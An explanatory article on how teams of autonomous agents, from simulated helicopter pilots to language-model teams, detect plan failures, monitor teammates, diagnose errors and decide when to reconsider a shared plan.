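# When a Team of Autonomous Agents Should Revise Its Shared Plan

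## What is a team plan, and how does it break down?

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, based on what it can observe. Several agents can share one task, such as two rovers exploring the same stretch of a planet, the simulated pilots of a helicopter company, or several language models writing one piece of software. A *team plan* is a plan whose steps are divided among several agents that mutually believe they are carrying it out together. Each agent sees only part of what happens, and the world changes while they work. When a step fails or a better option appears, the team has to decide whether to keep its plan.

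Computer scientists began to study the problem formally around 1990. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) assumed that agents' beliefs about the world and each other are neither complete nor correct, that their actions can fail, and that outside events can interrupt them. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) show that similar assumptions still fit teams of language-model agents. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, they write that each agent works from its own local context, has only a partial view of the task and the team, exchanges messages instead of sharing a memory, and may act on stale information.

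### Roles and mutual belief

Drivers in a convoy are a team, but drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they move at the same time and are coordinated by signs and rules. Levesque and colleagues attribute the difference to the convoy drivers' concern for the group effort as a whole, beyond their own individual trips.

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, explain that concern with the example of two cooks, Kate and Dan, who agree to make dinner. Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know exactly how the other makes their dish. But they cannot both use the same pan at once, so each has to plan around the other and warn the other about possible conflicts. For the dessert, both must know the details of how they will make it.

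In Grosz and Kraus's account, a group has a collaborative plan when its members mutually believe in a recipe for the whole activity, each member intends that the whole get done and that the others succeed at their parts, and every part has an individual or shared plan. Separate plans lack the intentions toward the others' success, so a cook who had only planned a lasagna would have no reason to care that the appetizer was burning. The account also allows the recipe to have gaps. Kate, for example, may have decided to make mushroom puffs without having chosen a recipe for them. A team is therefore often still completing its plan when it has to start changing it.

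A *role* is the part of a team plan that one agent or subteam is responsible for. Dan's role is to make the lasagna, while both cooks are responsible for making the dessert.

*Mutual belief* needs more care. For a program, a belief is a stored proposition that it treats as true. A team mutually believes something when every member believes it, every member believes that every member believes it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates what the extra levels add. Suppose every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each thinks that nobody else knows. Then one student says it aloud. No one has learned anything new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows. (The encyclopedia uses "mutual knowledge" for the situation before the announcement, which is weaker than mutual belief in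 the sense that research on teamwork gives the term.)

No program stores an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming* (2011) describes the usual shortcut, in which an agent treats something as mutually believed if it privately believes that all its teammates believe it. This is practical, but an agent may be wrong about what its teammates believe and have no sign of the error.

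Some joint work doesn't require the full tower. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) describe a General Y who finds an enemy camp but is too weak to attack it alone and has to move on. She lays traps behind the enemy and leaves a soldier to brief General Z, who will arrive at noon the next day knowing nothing of the camp. At 11:30 she receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z's force. Z arrives anyway and attacks, and the enemy retreats into the traps. The two generals won together, though they never both believed in the joint plan at the same time. It was enough that each held the right beliefs about the other when acting. Friedenberg and Halpern keep the stronger requirement for actions that must happen simultaneously. Their result suggests that when a team changes its plan, a teammate only has to hear of the change before its next contribution,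 which may be a good while later.

### Why a team has the harder problem

An agent working alone can simply give up a goal it finds impossible. In a team, the agent that discovers the goal is impossible may not be the one that has to act on that discovery.

Levesque and colleagues illustrate the problem with a convoy of two cars. Drivers A and B both intend for A to lead B until B knows the way home, and each knows that the other intends this. If A realizes that he does not know where B lives, his intention to lead B lapses, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off and leaving B puzzled. Or B may recognize the road, consider the job done, and pull over without A knowing why.

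The arrangement can fail even if neither driver makes such a discovery. When A takes a turn, B may conclude that A has given up leading and make other plans. When B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. Even if A would stop and wait, B may not realize this and may keep driving a faulty car for fear that A would misunderstand a stop. Considerate drivers can still have this problem, because each is unsure how the other will interpret their actions.

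When one member finds the goal impossible, the whole team should give it up, but as Levesque and colleagues write, "the team does not necessarily know enough to do so". The members also cannot agree to drop the goal whenever they lose mutual belief in it, because any passing uncertainty about a teammate would then end the plan. Levesque and colleagues instead propose a *joint commitment*, a shared commitment to a goal that no member may drop privately. Without something like this, a team easily falls into *miscoordination*, in which members act on different beliefs about which plan is in force.

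### Breakdowns in simulated helicopter companies

Milind Tambe, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, ran into these problems in working software. His group built agents that acted as pilots in a battlefield simulator the military used for training. A company of up to eight attack helicopters would fly from its home base to a holding point. Most of the company waited there while one or two scouts checked the position it would attack from. After the scouts reported, the others moved up, fired from behind cover, regrouped and flew home.

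In the first version, the programmers scripted the coordination in advance. For instance, a scout that had checked the battle position ran a step that informed the pilots waiting behind. Over time, pilots within a group came to coordinate only with their assigned partners. Each pilot had about 1,000 rules. *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments* (Tambe, 1996) reports that the company's helicopter tactics were adequate but its teamwork was inadequate in a three-day exercise in October 1995, held on a synthetic battlefield with up to 400 agents.

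On one mission, the scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely at the holding point for its report. On another, the commander recognized that the mission was complete and flew back to base alone, leaving the others at the battle position. The commander had lost its partner in the fighting, and the script gave it no other way to coordinate with the company. On a third mission, only one helicopter could see the targets. It attacked, and the others went home without firing.

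*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) lists the crashed scout, the lone commander and seven other cases from the demonstrations and exercises of 1995 and 1996.

| What went wrong | What followed |
|---|---|
| Every helicopter except one scout crashed or fell to enemy fire before the holding area | The scout checked the battle position anyway, then waited indefinitely for a company that no longer existed |
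| The initial orders gave the scouting role to nobody | The whole company waited at the holding point |
| One pilot processed its orders before the others did | It flew off toward the battle position and left its teammates at base |
| The commander sent instructions while some members were busy with other tasks | Those members missed the instructions and could not choose appropriate actions |
| One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle on the route and told nobody | The company planned a needless detour around it |
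| Every member ran out of ammunition | The company did not infer that its mission could not continue |
| Two companies used the same radio channels, and interference blocked a commander's first message | That commander's company hung indefinitely |

Better reporting would have prevented only some of these failures. The commander who left and the pilot who destroyed the vehicle each knew something the team needed to know. But the crashed scout could not report anything, and the waiting pilots had no rule for treating its silence as evidence. In the ammunition case, a member could know that its own missiles were gone, but no agent drew the conclusion about the mission, which depended on everyone's supply. The company without a scout had a defective plan before it took off, so a pilot watching for surprises during the flight would have seen none.

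The list of failures comes from demonstrations and doesn't include counts, so it is evidence of what kinds of breakdown occur but not of how often. Tambe first tried adding a special coordination rule for each failure. But the programmers had to run into a failure before they could write its rule, new failures kept turning up as the missions grew, and rules written for helicopters were hard to reuse elsewhere. He traced the breakdowns to the agents' design, which gave each pilot a representation of its own activities but not of the team's goal or of who was taking part in which joint step. He then built STEAM (short for "a Shell for Teamwork"), a set of about 300 general rules that gives each agent an explicit model of the team's joint activities and of its own obligations to its teammates.

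Agents built on language models have no such scripts, but they fail in similar ways. According to *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), they often continue an obsolete plan after public evidence that a teammate has changed strategy. An agent may even update its belief about the teammate's role and still carry on with the action it chose under the old belief. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) describes a failure that is nearly the reverse of the waiting helicopters. One agent wrongly announces that a phase of the task is complete, the other confirms it, and both stop with work left to do. In matching runs without messages, the agents kept going and finished the remaining subgoals.

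### Three robots and a failing battery

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Robot A brings a frame to a building site. Robot B brings four panels, one per trip. Robot C assembles the frame and panels, and has to finish within an hour. A has delivered the frame and B has delivered two panels when B's battery starts to drain faster than it should. B estimates that it can manage one more trip but probably not two. Only B can read its battery, while A and C can see whether panels arrive.

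Any change to the plan during execution is a *revision*, and there are two ways to make one. *Repair* changes the damaged part and keeps the rest. For example, B still fetches the third panel, and A, now free, fetches the fourth. *Replanning* makes a new plan from the present state without trying to preserve the old one. With the frame and two panels on site, A idle and B low on charge, a planner might send B to the charger at once and have A fetch both remaining panels. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared the two strategies in experiments and argued that closeness to the old plan is valuable in itself.

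*Plan distance* measures that closeness. *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, by Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, takes from that work a version that counts the actions appearing in only one of the two plans, old or new. The repair above removes one action (B fetches the fourth panel) and adds one (A fetches it), for a distance of 2. The fresh plan removes B's two trips and adds two trips for A and a visit to the charger, for a distance of 5. The paper notes that the count ignores order, so two plans with the same actions in opposite order are at distance zero, though one of them may not work.

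The distance between the old plan and the new one matters in a team because teammates base their own actions on the current plan. In an example from Talamadupula and colleagues, the rover Spirit depends on the rover Opportunity to send its experimental results back to base, so any new plan Opportunity makes for itself has to honor that commitment. Tewari's *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) treats each changed action as a disruption to the people and agents who relied on the old plan. Besides repairing and replanning, it includes a third response, abandoning the goal, for instance by handing the problem to a human.

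The robots face other decisions before they choose among these. *There's More to Life Than Making Plans* (Pollack and Horty, 1999) divides plan management into separate tasks, including monitoring the environment, assessing alternatives, managing commitments and coordinating with other agents. The three robots' work divides in a similar way.

- **Notice.** *Monitoring* means checking during execution whether the plan is still on course and still able to reach its goal. B can monitor its charge directly. C can only infer trouble from a late panel, by which time much of the hour may be gone.
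- **Reconsider.** *Reconsideration* reopens the question whether to keep the current plan, and it may end in keeping it, for example if B finds a shorter route to the panels. The condition that makes an agent reconsider or revise is a *trigger*. If B sets its trigger at the first dip in charge, it will stop to deliberate over dips that mean nothing.
- **Tell.** B has to decide whether to report a problem that is only probable, and whether A and C both need to hear of it.
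- **Choose a revision.** The team can repair the plan, replan or give up the deadline, and it has to settle which robot makes that choice.
- **Switch.** All the robots affected have to move to the new plan in time. If B heads for the charger after its third panel, believing that A has taken over the fourth, and A never received the message, the last panel stays in the store.

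## How does a team notice that its plan has failed?

The three robots at the building site could learn of trouble from three kinds of evidence. The first is a fact about the world, such as B's low charge. The second is a sign that a robot is not performing its role, such as a late panel from B. The third is a sign that the robots no longer agree on the plan. If A and B both set off to fetch the same panel, each can tell this from the other's movements. A team that monitors only one kind of evidence will miss failures that appear only in the others.

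### Conditions in the world

The simplest way to monitor a plan is to give each joint step a list of conditions. In STEAM, the teamwork rules that Tambe built after the helicopter failures, a designer can specify when the team has achieved a step, when it can no longer achieve it, and when the step has lost its purpose. For example, a pilot who sees enemy tanks on the route can check this against the conditions for the flight plan and conclude that the company can't complete it. For the robots, the step "bring the panels" might succeed when four panels are on site and fail when the store is empty.

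This works only if the designer thought of the condition and the agent's sensors detect it. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes a mission in which three simulated helicopter pilots were to fly to a waypoint, where the two attackers would land and wait while the scout flew ahead to find the enemy. All three were watching for the waypoint, but one attacker's sensor failed, so it flew on behind the scout while the other attacker landed. In another run, the scout found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it, but one of them did not receive the message and stayed behind indefinitely.

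Neither failing pilot detected any trouble in the conditions it was checking. But human observers quickly noticed both failures because the pilots were obviously doing different things. In a preliminary count, Kaminka and Tambe found that more than 30 percent of the failures reported from their helicopter and robot-soccer simulations involved breakdowns of this kind between teammates.

### Which role failures are fatal?

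A team also needs to know how one member's failure affects a joint step. STEAM lets designers specify this with logical constraints. Let *S* mean that the team can achieve the step, and let *a*, *b* and *c* mean that robots A, B and C perform their roles in it.

- **AND-combination:** *S* ⟺ *a* ∧ *b* ∧ *c*. The step needs every role.
- **OR-combination:** *S* ⟺ *a* ∨ *b* ∨ *c*. One performed role is enough.
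- **Role dependency:** *a* ⟹ *b*. A can perform its role only if B performs its own.

Designers can combine the constraints, and the team can then work out which single failures make the step unachievable. Here are three versions of the robots' task.

| Joint step | Requirement | Only A fails | Only B fails | Only C fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brings the frame, B brings the panels, C assembles them | *a* ∧ *b* ∧ *c* | Unachievable | Unachievable | Unachievable |
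| Either A or B can bring the remaining panels, and C fits them | (*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ *c* | Achievable | Achievable | Unachievable |
| The same, but A can enter the store only if B opens it | (*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ *c* ∧ (*a* ⟹ *b*) | Achievable | Unachievable | Unachievable |

In the last row, A can't serve as a backup for B because *a* depends on *b*. If *b* is false, *a* is false too, and nobody brings the panels. If only *a* is false, B still brings them. The whole requirement therefore reduces to *b* ∧ *c*. Helicopters flying in formation have the same structure. Any of them could carry on without most of the others, but all depend on the leader for their route, so losing the leader is critical.

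The constraints would also have helped the company that ran out of ammunition. An attack that needs at least one pilot able to fire is an OR-combination of the pilots' roles, so it becomes unachievable once every pilot's role has failed. But the team can conclude this only if it knows that each role has failed.

How a team notices that its plan has failed depends partly on the setting. Pilots can see that a teammate's helicopter has been destroyed, but soccer players have to judge from a teammate's movements whether it is running to receive a pass. STEAM adds a few general rules. One treats a role that nobody holds as unperformed, which would have revealed the problem when the company took off without a scout. When a critical role fails, the team looks for a substitute.

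Under the constraints, a role is either performed or not performed. B estimates that it can make one more trip but probably not two, which fits neither value, so someone still has to decide when a probable failure counts as a failure.

### Disagreement between teammates

It's often easier to tell whether two agents agree than whether each is acting correctly. In *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, Kaminka and Tambe give the example of a convoy whose cars are driving in different directions. An observer can see the problem without knowing the convoy's destination. Kaminka and Tambe call their four-step method *socially attentive monitoring* because an agent checks the relationships between teammates as well as progress toward the goal.

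1. **Infer each teammate's plan.** The observer has a library of the team's possible plans, arranged as a tree from the overall mission down to individual maneuvers. It marks every plan that fits what a teammate is doing. An attacker on the ground might be waiting at the waypoint or obeying an order from headquarters to halt. A scout flying low might still be following the flight plan, or it might have passed the waypoint and begun to scout.
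2. **Choose an explanation for the whole team.** With two possible plans for each of three pilots, an outside observer has eight combinations to consider. It scores each one by its *coherence*, the number of agents divided by the number of different plans. If all three pilots share a plan, the score is 3. If they follow two plans it is 1.5, and if they follow three it is 1. The observer picks the highest score, on the assumption that teammates are trying to work together and usually succeed.
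3. **Compare the plans.** The observer works down the tree, comparing the plans that the team should be carrying out jointly. Any difference is a failure of teamwork. The comparison stops at individual maneuvers, where members may properly do different things.
4. **Diagnose the difference.** The observer works backward from plans to beliefs. An agent that continues a plan presumably believes that none of the conditions for ending it hold. An agent that has just started a plan presumably believes that the conditions for starting it do.

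In the waypoint case, the failing attacker believes it has not reached the waypoint. It sees its teammate land and infers that the teammate has switched to waiting, which requires having reached the waypoint. Their beliefs about reaching the waypoint therefore contradict each other. The failing attacker can then adopt its teammate's belief and land, or discuss the matter first.

The diagnosis is sometimes unclear. If the old plan has *T* possible reasons for ending and the new one has *P* possible reasons for starting, there can be up to 2^*T* × 2^*P* combinations. Kaminka and Tambe discard the inconsistent combinations and prefer those that require the fewest assumptions.

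Kaminka and Tambe (1998), in *What is Wrong With Us?*, tested an early version in which only one of the three pilots monitored the others. They tried every combination of pilots missing the waypoint, first with an attacker as the monitor and then with the scout. At least one pilot failed in 14 cases, and the monitoring pilot detected 11 of them and correctly explained 9. Pilots that relied only on their own sensors would have detected none. In two of the three missed cases, all three pilots had overlooked the waypoint and flown on together, so the monitor had no disagreement to detect. These were variations on a single scenario, so the proportions may not hold for other missions.

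#### False alarms and missed failures

Kaminka and Tambe later proved what such monitoring can guarantee. Their proofs assume that every joint plan involves the whole team and that the plans an observer considers for a teammate always include the true one.

| Who monitors | Preferred explanation | False alarms | Missed disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The one with most agreement | None | Possible |
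| One agent | The one with most disagreement | Possible | None |
| One agent | Both, with a further check when they conflict | None after the check | None after the check |
| Every agent, each watching the key agents | The one with most agreement | None | None |

The first two rows follow from which explanations are possible. If the team agrees, full agreement is one possible explanation, so an observer that prefers agreement will choose it, or another explanation with equal agreement, and raise no alarm. If the team disagrees, at least one possible explanation includes a disagreement, so an observer that prefers disagreement will choose one that does.

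No fixed rule based on coherence alone can give a single observer both guarantees. Suppose the robots' charger is next to the panel store. When B drives that way, A sees the same thing whether B is fetching a panel or giving up to recharge. A has the same explanations to choose from in both cases, so a fixed rule picks the same one both times and is wrong in one of them.

In the waypoint scenario, an attacker that preferred agreement missed two of the six disagreements. When it preferred disagreement, it missed none but raised an alarm in all eight cases, including the two in which the pilots agreed. Using both explanations reduced the cases that needed a further check from eight to four.

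When every member monitors the others, one can catch what another misses. In one of the two cases the attacker missed, both attackers had landed, but the scout had overlooked the waypoint and was still following the flight plan. To the attackers, the scout seemed to be scouting ahead as planned. But the scout could see them on the ground, and no pilot following the flight plan would have landed, so it detected that something was wrong.

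This works because of what Kaminka and Tambe call *key agents*. An agent is key for two plans if its behavior under one never looks like its behavior under the other. Suppose two members are following different plans, and a third agent is key for those plans. Its behavior can match at most one of them, so at least one of the two members will see it doing something that doesn't fit the plan that member is following. If the team has a key agent for every pair of plans and everyone watches the key agents, at least one member will detect each disagreement, and nobody will raise a false alarm.

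The helicopter company has four joint plans. Its attackers fly under the flight plan but land to wait at the waypoint, so they are key agents for that pair. They also land when headquarters orders a halt, so an observer can't tell waiting from halting by watching them. The observer can tell by watching the scout, which flies ahead while the attackers wait but lands during a halt. Watching the scout and one attacker is enough to distinguish every pair of plans. Since the two attackers behave alike, the logic of the proof would allow the company to ignore one of them, which could save a lot of watching in a large team with many members in the same role. Where a pair of plans has no key agent, the designer can require a message at that point or change the roles so that they look different, for example by moving the robots' charger away from the store.

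The guarantees cover only disagreement. If the scout searches forever for an enemy that isn't there, all three pilots correctly believe they are still waiting for it to finish. They agree but never complete the mission, so the team still needs to monitor the world. The assumption about the library of plans is also hard to meet. Helicopter pilots with a fixed set of tactics can meet it, but language-model agents can make up new plans, so an observer's library may not contain the right one.

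### Overhearing routine messages

Agents that are spread across several computers or sites may not be able to see each other. They could report their progress, but this takes many messages. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a simulated evacuation by 11 agents, including eight helicopter pilots and a route planner. In their normal work, the agents exchanged about 100 messages in a 15-minute run. Regular reports detailed enough to track the team would have taken about 50,000 messages, and reporting only the start and end of each plan would have taken about 2,000.

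The researchers built a system called Overseer that used only those routine messages. Each agent sent about one message for every 20 changes of state, so Overseer had to infer the other changes.

Between messages, Overseer estimated the team's progress from the average length of each step. If a step lasted 1/*λ* minutes on average, Overseer calculated the probability that it was still running after *t* minutes as e^(−*λt*). By this formula, a step that averages five minutes has a 37 percent chance of still running after five minutes.

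When one member of a subteam announced a new step, Overseer assumed that the rest of the subteam had started it too. It also updated its estimate of what other subteams in the same larger plan were doing. For example, if a transport helicopter began its part of the landing, the escorts had probably begun theirs.

Overseer also drew conclusions from missing messages. It learned from earlier runs which changes of plan the team usually announced. If the team normally sent a message before starting to land and none had arrived, the team was probably still in flight. A missing message can also be a sign of trouble. *Monitoring Deployed Agent Teams* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe) reports that Overseer noticed delayed or missing messages and so detected failures the researchers hadn't considered.

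Across ten runs, Overseer's best estimate of the team's current state was correct 84 percent of the time on average, and between 72 and 97 percent in individual runs. When it modeled each agent separately and ignored their teamwork, it was correct less than 4 percent of the time. Kaminka and colleagues compared it with people on three of the runs. The five novices did not average more than 70 percent on any run. The one expert, who was the paper's first author, did better than Overseer on one run and worse on two.

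These figures measure how well Overseer tracked the team, not how often it detected failures. Its predictions about messages worked less well in two runs where agents crashed or stopped responding. It had learned them from successful runs, and a team in trouble sends different messages. When the researchers hid a random 10 percent of messages from Overseer, its accuracy fell by less than 8 points in two test runs and by slightly more than 10 in a third.

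Overseer was efficient because it assumed that teammates agreed on a plan. With *M* possible plans and *N* agents, there are about *M^N* combinations to consider, but only about *M* in which everyone agrees. The assumption also meant that Overseer could not represent a team split between two plans. It could still detect many splits, because it would overhear a message that fit none of its current hypotheses about what the team was doing.

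### Which action or agent caused the failure?

C may know that the third panel is missing without knowing why. Engineers have long used *model-based diagnosis* to find faults in machines. They compare what a device does with a model of what it should do, and look for faulty components that would explain the difference. Cees Witteveen, Nico Roos and colleagues applied this to plans, treating the steps of a plan as its components. *Models and Methods for Plan Diagnosis* (Roos and Witteveen, 2009) defines a diagnosis as a set of steps for which assuming failure removes the conflict between the predicted state and the observed one.

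To deliver a panel, B has to load it, drive to the site and unload it. A failure in any of these steps would explain why C has no panel. If A saw B leave the store with a panel on board, a loading failure is no longer a likely explanation. Diagnosticians often prefer the explanation with the fewest failures. Roos and Witteveen argue that it can also make sense to prefer the explanation that gives the strongest predictions about what the team will observe next.

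One failure in a team can also cause others. C can't fit the third panel because B never delivered it. *Cooperative Monitoring to Diagnose Multiagent Plans* (Micalizio and Torasso, 2014) separates such secondary failures from the primary ones that caused them. Without that distinction, the robots might waste time repairing C. In the paper's method, each agent diagnoses its own actions and gets information from teammates about what it can't observe.

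Diagnosis also requires a record of what happened. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) note that earlier research on teams of agents concentrated on assigning blame. They look at what happens before and after blame is assigned, and point out that an agent that may have to explain itself later needs to decide what information to keep.

#### Failure attribution in language-model teams

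Teams of language models usually leave a full written log, but they have no formal model of how each action should work. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could read the log of a failed run and find the cause. They define the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Their collection, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 teams. Most of the teams came from a program that designs a team for each task, and one was Magentic-One, a carefully built system.

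Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling the errors. Each was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels, which they settled by discussion. The labels treated as correct are therefore careful human judgments, and nobody tested them by rerunning each task with the mistake corrected.

The researchers tried three ways of using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The table gives the results, as percentages, when the model did not know the right answer to the task, just as a working team would not know it.

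| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent responsible for the failure. But on the generated teams, all three methods were worse than guessing at finding the responsible step. Averaged over tests that supplied the task's right answer and tests that didn't, the best accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell to nearly zero.

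The answers were often close, though. On the Magentic-One logs, the method that read the whole log at once placed the error within five steps of the correct one 43 percent of the time. Over many runs, all three methods also correctly identified which agent made the most decisive errors. That helps a developer decide which agent to improve, but it is less useful to a team that has to fix its current plan.

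Results have improved since then. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested a range of methods, including language models from nine families, on 126 of the logs from generated teams. The best method found the right step 45 percent of the time and the worst 5 percent, compared with 12 percent for guessing. Finding the step is still harder than finding the agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same gap for every method it compares. In one of its tests on the Magentic-One logs, direct screening by a language model found the agent 53 percent of the time and the step 19 percent.

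Some newer benchmarks don't need human labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew the cause. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each benchmark it examined, a simple predictor that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1. On a benchmark with both kinds of error, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. So high scores on inserted errors are weak evidence that a method will work on a team's own mistakes.

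A team that is still working also has to detect failure before the log is complete. Zhao and colleagues tested how well various methods could predict failure partway through a run. They used a score on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that every failing run gets a higher risk rating than every successful one. Scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 on programming tasks and from 0.54 to 0.65 on customer-service tasks. Each run involved a single agent, whereas a team may have the added problem that no member sees the whole log.

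A team can often act without a full diagnosis. In one of Kaminka and Tambe's tests, neither attacker received the scout's call to join it. The scout correctly concluded that they weren't coming, although it was wrong about the reason, which it took to be an order from headquarters to halt. In the same way, A can take over the fourth panel as soon as it knows that B won't bring it. Whether B has a bad battery or a broken wheel matters when the team decides what B should do next.

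### The costs of monitoring and false alarms

Monitoring uses messages, computing power and attention. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reading the whole log at once took about 17,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Combining that with the step-by-step method took about 149,000 tokens and raised accuracy on the Magentic-One steps from 4 to 12 percent. The extra processing might be worthwhile for a developer after a serious failure, but it is a lot to do during every task.

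Team members who observe their environment well can monitor each other less, because better knowledge of the environment can partly replace knowledge of teammates. Kaminka and Tambe drew this conclusion from two versions of their simulated soccer team, in which they measured how long players took to agree again after one of them changed the plan. In the 1997 team, the defenders took 57.5 time steps on average without communication and 6.8 with it. In the 1998 team, whose players were better at observing the game, the figures were 13.0 and 4.0. Removing communication also made the 1997 team lose by significantly more goals, but did not significantly worsen the 1998 team's results.

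False alarms are easy to underestimate because most checks take place when nothing is wrong. Suppose the robots make 1,000 checks and the plan has failed in 20 of them. A monitor that catches 90 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other checks will produce 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is correct.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the team does after an alarm. If C only has to ask B by radio whether the panel is coming, 98 unnecessary questions may be worth asking to catch 18 failures, especially since an undetected failure can leave a team waiting forever. But if the robots stop work and reassign their tasks after each alarm, the false ones could use up the hour. Asking is also riskier for helicopters in hostile territory, where a radio message can reveal their position. Such a team has good reason to prefer explanations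 in which its members agree, and to rely on several members watching so that one notices what another has missed.

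## How often should agents reconsider a plan that still seems to work?

False alarms waste time on a plan that is working, but an agent can also waste time without any alarm by stopping to check whether something better has turned up. On its way to the store for a panel, robot B might notice a shorter route, a free charger or an idle robot A, and it could rethink its trip each time. It will miss some improvements if it never does this, but it may spend much of the hour thinking if it always does.

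Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this trade-off mostly for agents that work alone. Their results are a good starting point for a team, but a lone agent has no teammates relying on its plan.

### Plans as filters

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argued that plans are useful partly because they reduce how much an agent has to think. The world can change while an agent deliberates, so an agent that weighs every possible action may find a good answer to a situation that no longer exists. A plan limits what the agent has to consider. Someone who plans to attend a meeting only has to work out how to get there. She can ignore options that would make her miss it, and she can make further plans on the assumption that she will be there.

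In one design for an artificial agent, every new option goes through a *compatibility filter*. Options that fit the agent's existing plans go on to *deliberation*, the slower process of weighing options against each other. The filter normally drops the rest. But a *filter override* contains conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. If an option meets one of them, the agent reconsiders the part of its plan that conflicts with the option, though it may decide to keep that part.

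Filtering has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. For example, the compatibility filter might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. A check this simple will make mistakes. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets some incompatible options through and "clogged" if it blocks some compatible ones, and they think an imperfect filter can still be useful.

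"Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" calls an agent *cautious* if an option that conflicts with its plan makes it reconsider, and *bold* if it carries on regardless. The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty display by replacing its picture tube and takes a new tube along.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
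|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, it is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, the thinking cost more than the repair saved |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
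| There is a spare tube on site, worse than the one Rosie brought | Carries on | Yes |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would be easy | Carries on | No |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would keep Rosie from important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube but would have chosen the better one after some thought. Bratman and colleagues say this does not count against Rosie's design, because the benefit of the better tube would not have justified the thinking needed to choose it.

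No setting of the override avoids every bad outcome. If Rosie reconsiders less readily, it wastes less time but misses more easy improvements, so the designer has to judge which mistake is worse. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there might be another way to fix the display. If all the tubes are similar, it should ignore the spares. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could eventually adjust its own thresholds, raising them after too much fruitless deliberation and lowering them after too many missed opportunities.

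A useful override is an imperfect estimate, made with little computation, of whether deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change. If the override reopened the plan only when deliberation would lead to such a change, the agent could skip the deliberation and adopt the new option every time.

### What should the test compare?

Bratman and colleagues left the conditions for the override open. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher Cariani, reviews several attempts to specify them and proposes a general rule. Many of the attempts used Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear while it works, so it often has to decide whether to keep heading for the hole it chose.

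Pollack and Ringuette's agent reopened its plan when a new hole was worth more points than the current one by some threshold. An agent heading for a 7-point hole might ignore a 2-point hole but consider a 9-point one. This test takes little computation, but Cariani objects that it is too closely tied to one version of the game. Suppose an agent's goal is to reach 100 points as early as possible, and it already has 99. It is heading for a 5-point hole when a 1-point hole opens right beside it. The new hole would let it finish sooner, but an agent that only compares points will ignore it.

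Cariani considers two more general tests. An agent could reconsider at fixed intervals, but the passage of time isn't in itself a reason to rethink. Or it could compare how desirable the two options are overall, but it would then have to work out most of what it would consider in deliberation, so the test would save little thinking.

His own rule compares options on single features that the agent already knows or can estimate at almost no cost, such as a hole's points or its distance. He calls these features *known determinants* of desirability. Let *d*ᵢ score an option on feature *i*, with higher scores for better options. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one feature,

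*d*ᵢ(new option) − *d*ᵢ(current plan) > *τ*ᵢ

where *τ*ᵢ is the threshold for that feature. The new option must also answer the same question as the part of the plan it challenges. A new hole competes with the hole the agent is heading for, and not with everything else the agent intends. In the 100-point case, progress toward 100 can be a feature of its own.

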